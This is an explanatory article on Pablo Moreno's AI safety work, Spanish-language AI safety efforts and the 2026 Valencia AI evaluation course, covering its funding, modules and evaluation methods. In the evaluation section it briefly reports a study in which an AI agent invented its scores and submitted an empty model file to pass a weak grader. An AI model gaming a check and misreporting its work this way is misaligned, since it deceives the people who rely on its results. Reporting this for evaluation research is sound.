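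Moreno planned to spend one day each weekend writing clear explanations of difficult papers on causality and AI safety, a practice known in the field as distillation. He expected this to teach him the subject much as the postdoc would have, but to have far less impact. He promised a series but fell well short of it, with two posts on LessWrong under the name PabloAMC. One, which he labelled a distillation, is about how AI agents that learn from rewards behave when someone modifies their actions. The other proposes causal representation learning as a way to prevent goal misgeneralisation, in which a system carries the wrong goal from its training into new situations.

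He did find a part-time job explaining research. By January 2023 he was a science communicator at FAR.AI, though its profile of him, *Pablo Moreno*, now describes the work in the past tense. It is unclear how long he stayed or what he wrote. According to his website, he has worked at Xanadu since September 2022. The site also lists AI model evaluations among his interests and includes a 2025 paper on the subject.

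In December 2022 Moreno still described the postdoc as postponed. The hub depended on it, because he hoped to gain expertise in Chicago and then move back to Spain. He did not build the hub in the form he had described.

### A public list of researchers

Moreno had found Veitch through a community of academics set up by the Future of Life Institute, which had rejected his postdoc proposal. On 11 December 2022 he published a short post on the EA Forum giving four reasons why the community was useful.

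The institute publishes a list of academics who want to work on AI safety, with their specialities. Moreno wrote that earlier spreadsheets were hard to find and didn't make clear which problems people were interested in or whether they wanted to be known for working on them. He thought a public list also improved the field's reputation by showing that academics consider the problem important and tractable. The institute's Vitalik Buterin fellowships for doctoral students and postdocs gave newcomers a visible career path. The community also helped researchers learn about one another's work, which made living far from the main centres of AI safety less of a disadvantage.

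Moreno used himself as an example, since he thought he would probably never have met Veitch without the community. Antb's question the following month suggests that such a list was needed but had limits, since Hernández-Orallo already belonged to the community and Antb had not found him. A list also has to be kept up to date. Moreno's own entry, the Future of Life Institute's *Pablo Antonio Moreno Casares*, still places him at the Complutense University, where he finished in December 2022. It lists his interests as using causality to give AI systems the right incentives and to help them learn what people prefer.

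Moreno also helped review applications for the institute's doctoral fellowship that year. He found most of those he read outstanding, and noticed that most came from a handful of universities. He concluded that the programme could grow without losing quality and might be a good place for donors to give. The quality of the applications supports this better than where they came from. If good applicants come from only a few universities, a larger programme may take more people from the same places unless it also reaches students elsewhere, including in Spain. The post received no comments, so nobody asked him about this there.

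### AI safety in Spanish

Moreno does not appear to have run any AI safety programme in Spanish himself. Other people have started several, most of them recent and aimed at beginners.

*LANAIS Latin American Network for AI Safety Kick Off* announced an online launch for 28 June 2025. The network's founders said that interest was growing across Latin America, but that local efforts were often isolated, short of money or cut off from the international discussion. *ENAIS AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter Spanish Edition* invited Spanish speakers of any level, wherever they lived, to a part-time online course in February and March 2026. Angel Tenorio in Mexico and Osmani Redondo in Spain led the course, which covered the capabilities and risks of AI, strategies for making it safe, and governance. A Spanish-speaking AI safety community also holds monthly online meetings, sponsored by BlueDot Impact,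 which runs AI safety courses. Speakers at its Madrid meeting in April 2026 included people from AI Safety Barcelona and from an observatory of global catastrophic risks.

Reading material is scarcer. *Starting a Spanish Language AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) reports very little rigorous writing in Spanish and no official translations of many of the basic texts. Osmani Redondo, who also coordinates BlueDot Impact's activities in Spain, thinks translation alone would not be enough. Redondo has seen effective altruism's foreign appearance put off academics and professionals in Spain and Latin America, and wants original work in Spanish that applies the ideas to local conditions.

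These courses and meetings would give someone like Antb an introduction and some company, but not a doctoral supervisor. Redondo describes a similar gap for people who organise and support research. Directors of regional groups say that without a clear path or credentials, good people quietly leave the field for jobs that offer them.

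## What is the AI evaluation course in Valencia, and what was his part in it?

The International Programme on AI Evaluation: Capabilities and Safety is a part-time course on how to measure what AI systems can do, how they tend to behave and how safe they are. It first ran from February to May 2026, mostly online, and finished with a week in Valencia. Moreno announced it on LessWrong and the EA Forum in *International Programme on AI Evaluations*, writing, "I am helping set up a new skilling-up academic program".

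"Helping" seems to be the right word for Moreno's part. José Hernández-Orallo, with whom Moreno interned in 2021, founded and directs the course, according to the University of Cambridge's *Professor José Hernández-Orallo*. Hernández-Orallo's other employer, the Universitat Politècnica de València, called him the course's "driving force" in *European AI Law* (2026). The course's website refers to academic directors in the plural, so Hernández-Orallo probably shared the job.

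It is unclear which parts of the organising Moreno did. He also wrote for the monthly AI evaluation newsletter that Hernández-Orallo founded. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* lists him among eight contributors, but the May and June issues do not list him.

### Two things called evaluation

The EA Forum's *AI evaluations and standards* divides evaluations by purpose. Capability evaluations measure how powerful a model is, and safety evaluations test for dangerous behaviour. In his announcement, Moreno focused more on method, writing that people use "evaluation" for both benchmarking and red-teaming and often confuse the two.

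A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Because every system is given the same tasks, the scores show which one does better on average. Red-teamers act as adversaries and search for anything that makes a system misbehave. A model that refuses 99% of the harmful requests in a benchmark has a good score, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one request that works. Finding such a request doesn't show how often ordinary users would run into the problem, and a red team that finds none may not have looked hard enough.

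Moreno thought this confusion left people unaware of which methods exist and how to combine them to offset each one's limitations. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) argued more broadly that several schools of evaluation had developed in isolation, used conflicting terms and overlooked one another's work. Hernández-Orallo, the course's founder, co-wrote the paper, so it reflects his views and is not independent support for Moreno.

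Moreno had already written about AI evaluation in June 2025, in a post called "Recent progress on the science of evaluations". It had 11 points and no comments on the EA Forum about a month later.

The newsletter gives many examples of why evaluators want better methods. The February issue reported an analysis of 60 language model benchmarks. Half were saturated, meaning they could no longer separate the best systems, mostly because they were old or had too few questions. The *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* described a survey of 231 benchmarks that 11 developers cited when they released models in 2025. Of these, 63% were used by only one developer each, which makes it hard to compare companies. In another study, an AI agent invented its scores and submitted an empty model file, because the grader checked only whether the numbers looked valid.

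The same issue of AI Evaluation Digest reported a more careful test. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was competitive on the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself had reported but did worse on a set that CAISI had kept back. CAISI judged it to be about eight months behind the best American models. To combine the results, CAISI used item response theory, a method from psychological testing. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is:

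1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is one half, and if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, it rises to 73%. Unlike an average score, which treats all questions alike, item response theory estimates difficulty and ability together, so evaluators can compare systems that answered different questions and predict how they would do on others.

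The method cannot correct for bad questions, however. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* described a study that applied it to a standard collection of machine-learning datasets. The datasets it rated hardest were broken, and it ranked a program built to get every answer wrong above a perfect one.

### How the course worked

The course had 40 places, all with full scholarships, according to its website, *The world's first academic programme dedicated to AI Evaluation*. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for it, though the size of the grant is unclear. The sponsor was ValgrAI, which the Generalitat Valenciana's *Valgrai* describes as a non-profit foundation made up of the regional government, companies and the region's five public universities. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity, helped with administration.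 A course with a fixed number of places and a final diploma gives a funder something definite to count, which the Barcelona organisers had found hard to offer.

The website advertised 150 hours: 90 online for lectures, activities and networking, 20 of hands-on courses and 40 in Valencia. Participants would earn an Expert Diploma from ValgrAI worth 15 European credits, a quarter of the usual 60 for a one-year master's. At 25 hours a credit, that is about 375 hours of work, made up of the scheduled 150 and another 225 for private study and the project. Moreno told applicants to expect roughly 20 hours a week. At that rate, 375 hours would take nearly 19 weeks, slightly longer than the course lasted.

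The course had ten modules. The first three introduced evaluation, explained how language models and other AI systems work, and covered metrics and experimental design. The next ones covered benchmarks, red-teaming and construct-based evaluation, which starts by defining the ability or trait a test is supposed to measure. The rest covered mechanistic interpretability, alignment and control, governance, and the effects of AI on society. Control here means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it works against its overseers.

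Each module had a small project in which participants practised with common tools, such as Inspect, a program for running evaluations. They also worked in small teams, with mentors, on an original study meant to be publishable. The teams were to start before the week in Valencia and present their progress there. Workshops that week were to cover dangers including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

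The organisers recruited teachers from universities including Cambridge, Stanford and Princeton, from the EU's AI Office and the British government's AI institute, and from companies such as Google DeepMind. Teachers also came from FAR.AI, Redwood Research and Epoch AI, the three organisations where the Spanish researchers on Moreno's 2023 list for Antb worked. It is unclear whether he was involved in recruiting these teachers. Some of the teaching was open to everyone. Tom Dietterich and Joel Leibo gave the first public seminars, Dietterich on estimating uncertainty and Leibo on evaluating groups of AI systems that interact.

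### Why make it academic?

One of Moreno's two reasons for an academic course was that AI safety was maturing into a well-defined research area and should have courses like any other. This follows from his 2022 argument that the field belonged in universities. PabloAMC had also written on LessWrong that he wanted AI safety to become "just another academic research field".

Evaluation is a good place to try this because it has methods that students can learn and practise. But the field is less settled than his description suggests. Only a year before the course began, Burden and colleagues found researchers using conflicting terms. The first guidance from Evals-Consensus, a project that consulted researchers, companies and policymakers to agree on good practice, came out in June 2026, just after the course ended. A course could help to settle the field, since people who learn all the methods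 together may be less likely to ignore half of them later.

His second reason was that credentials could provide "the signal and reliability" needed to inform important decisions about AI. He accepted that people can do great work without an academic background. But an official who receives an alarming evaluation may have no way to judge the evaluators.

European regulators already face this problem. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models can use outside evaluations to help show that they comply. In a call for participants in a workshop on evaluators' qualifications, the European Commission said suitable requirements for independence and qualifications were "critical" to the system's credibility. Its AI Office was still consulting experts about what to require. Hernández-Orallo, the course's founder, has since joined the scientific panel of 60 experts that advises the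 office, so he is well placed to explain what the course's graduates know.

Regulators may still not accept the diploma, which comes from a foundation, and few employers have probably met anyone who holds it. For now, much of its value as a signal may come from how hard it was to get a place. Anyone selected from a large pool of applicants probably looked capable before the course began, so an employer can't easily tell how much of a graduate's ability came from the course.

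### Other ways into the field

Moreno divided the existing training into bootcamps such as ML4Good and ARENA, online courses such as those of BlueDot Impact, and mentored research programmes such as MATS. He believed there was a gap in both content and format, because none was an academic programme about evaluation.

*Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* (2026) advertised a three-week bootcamp in Berkeley surveying technical alignment, for applicants chosen by their estimated mathematical strength. Three working weeks come to about 120 hours, which is less than the scheduled time of the Valencia course and about a third of its total workload. But Iliad students had to keep only August free, while the Valencia course took half of each working week for about four months.

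The course's 20 hours a week probably suited doctoral students better than the other group Moreno hoped to attract, people who might make decisions about AI. An official with a full-time job would struggle to find that much time. BlueDot's courses and that winter's introductory course in Spanish were easier to fit around work but offered less practice in research.

Mentored programmes offer more research practice to fewer people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes ten fellows who spent three months on research in Cape Town, with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere. About one applicant in 100 got in. The Valencia course took four times as many people, who spent much of their time learning a range of methods before and alongside a team project. That range is more useful to someone who has to commission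 evaluations or judge other people's, though someone who already has a research question would probably learn more from a mentor.

### What came of it

*Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* (Mason-Williams, 2026) reports that more than 600 people applied for the 40 places. This suggests that Moreno was right about the demand, although free places and well-known teachers would attract applicants to most courses.

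In May the newsletter reported that a "30+ cohort" was finishing its team projects in the final week. It is unclear whether some of the 40 had dropped out, could not travel, or were missing from a loose count. It is also unclear how many projects have become papers.

Israel Mason-Williams, who was already doing a doctorate on AI, has given the fullest account of the course by a participant. In Valencia he presented research on how AI models' behavioural tendencies affect their performance on reasoning tasks. The research was part of AgentGuard, a collaboration with Microsoft Research that Hernández-Orallo also lists among his projects. So the course could bring a student close to current research, but this project would probably have gone ahead without it.

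Mason-Williams wrote that the course had made him better at judging whether a test measures what it is supposed to, and that the right evaluation depends on the question someone is asking. This is close to what Moreno hoped people would learn. Mason-Williams also valued the mix of disciplines, which included psychometrics, statistics and the study of how people use computers. His article appeared as news on his doctoral programme's website, where strong criticism would be surprising, and his satisfaction is weak evidence of what the other 39 students thought.

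Moreno described the 2026 course as a pilot that the organisers intended to expand into a full master's degree the following academic year. That year has begun, and it is unclear whether the degree has gone ahead. The course's website has an invitation to "join the next cohort" but still lists the 2026 dates. In early December 2026, the training menu on ValgrAI's notice for a research meeting, *XXXI Matinal de Investigación* (2026), still included a link to the AI Evaluation Programme, but this does not establish that a second edition has been scheduled.

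It is also unclear how many participants came from Spain and which countries the others came from. The organisers looked for students worldwide, and the course was probably taught in English, judging by the publicity and most of the advertised teachers' institutions. Someone in Antb's position could have done nearly all of it from home and then met Hernández-Orallo's group in Valencia, but they would have needed good English and would have competed with applicants from around the world.
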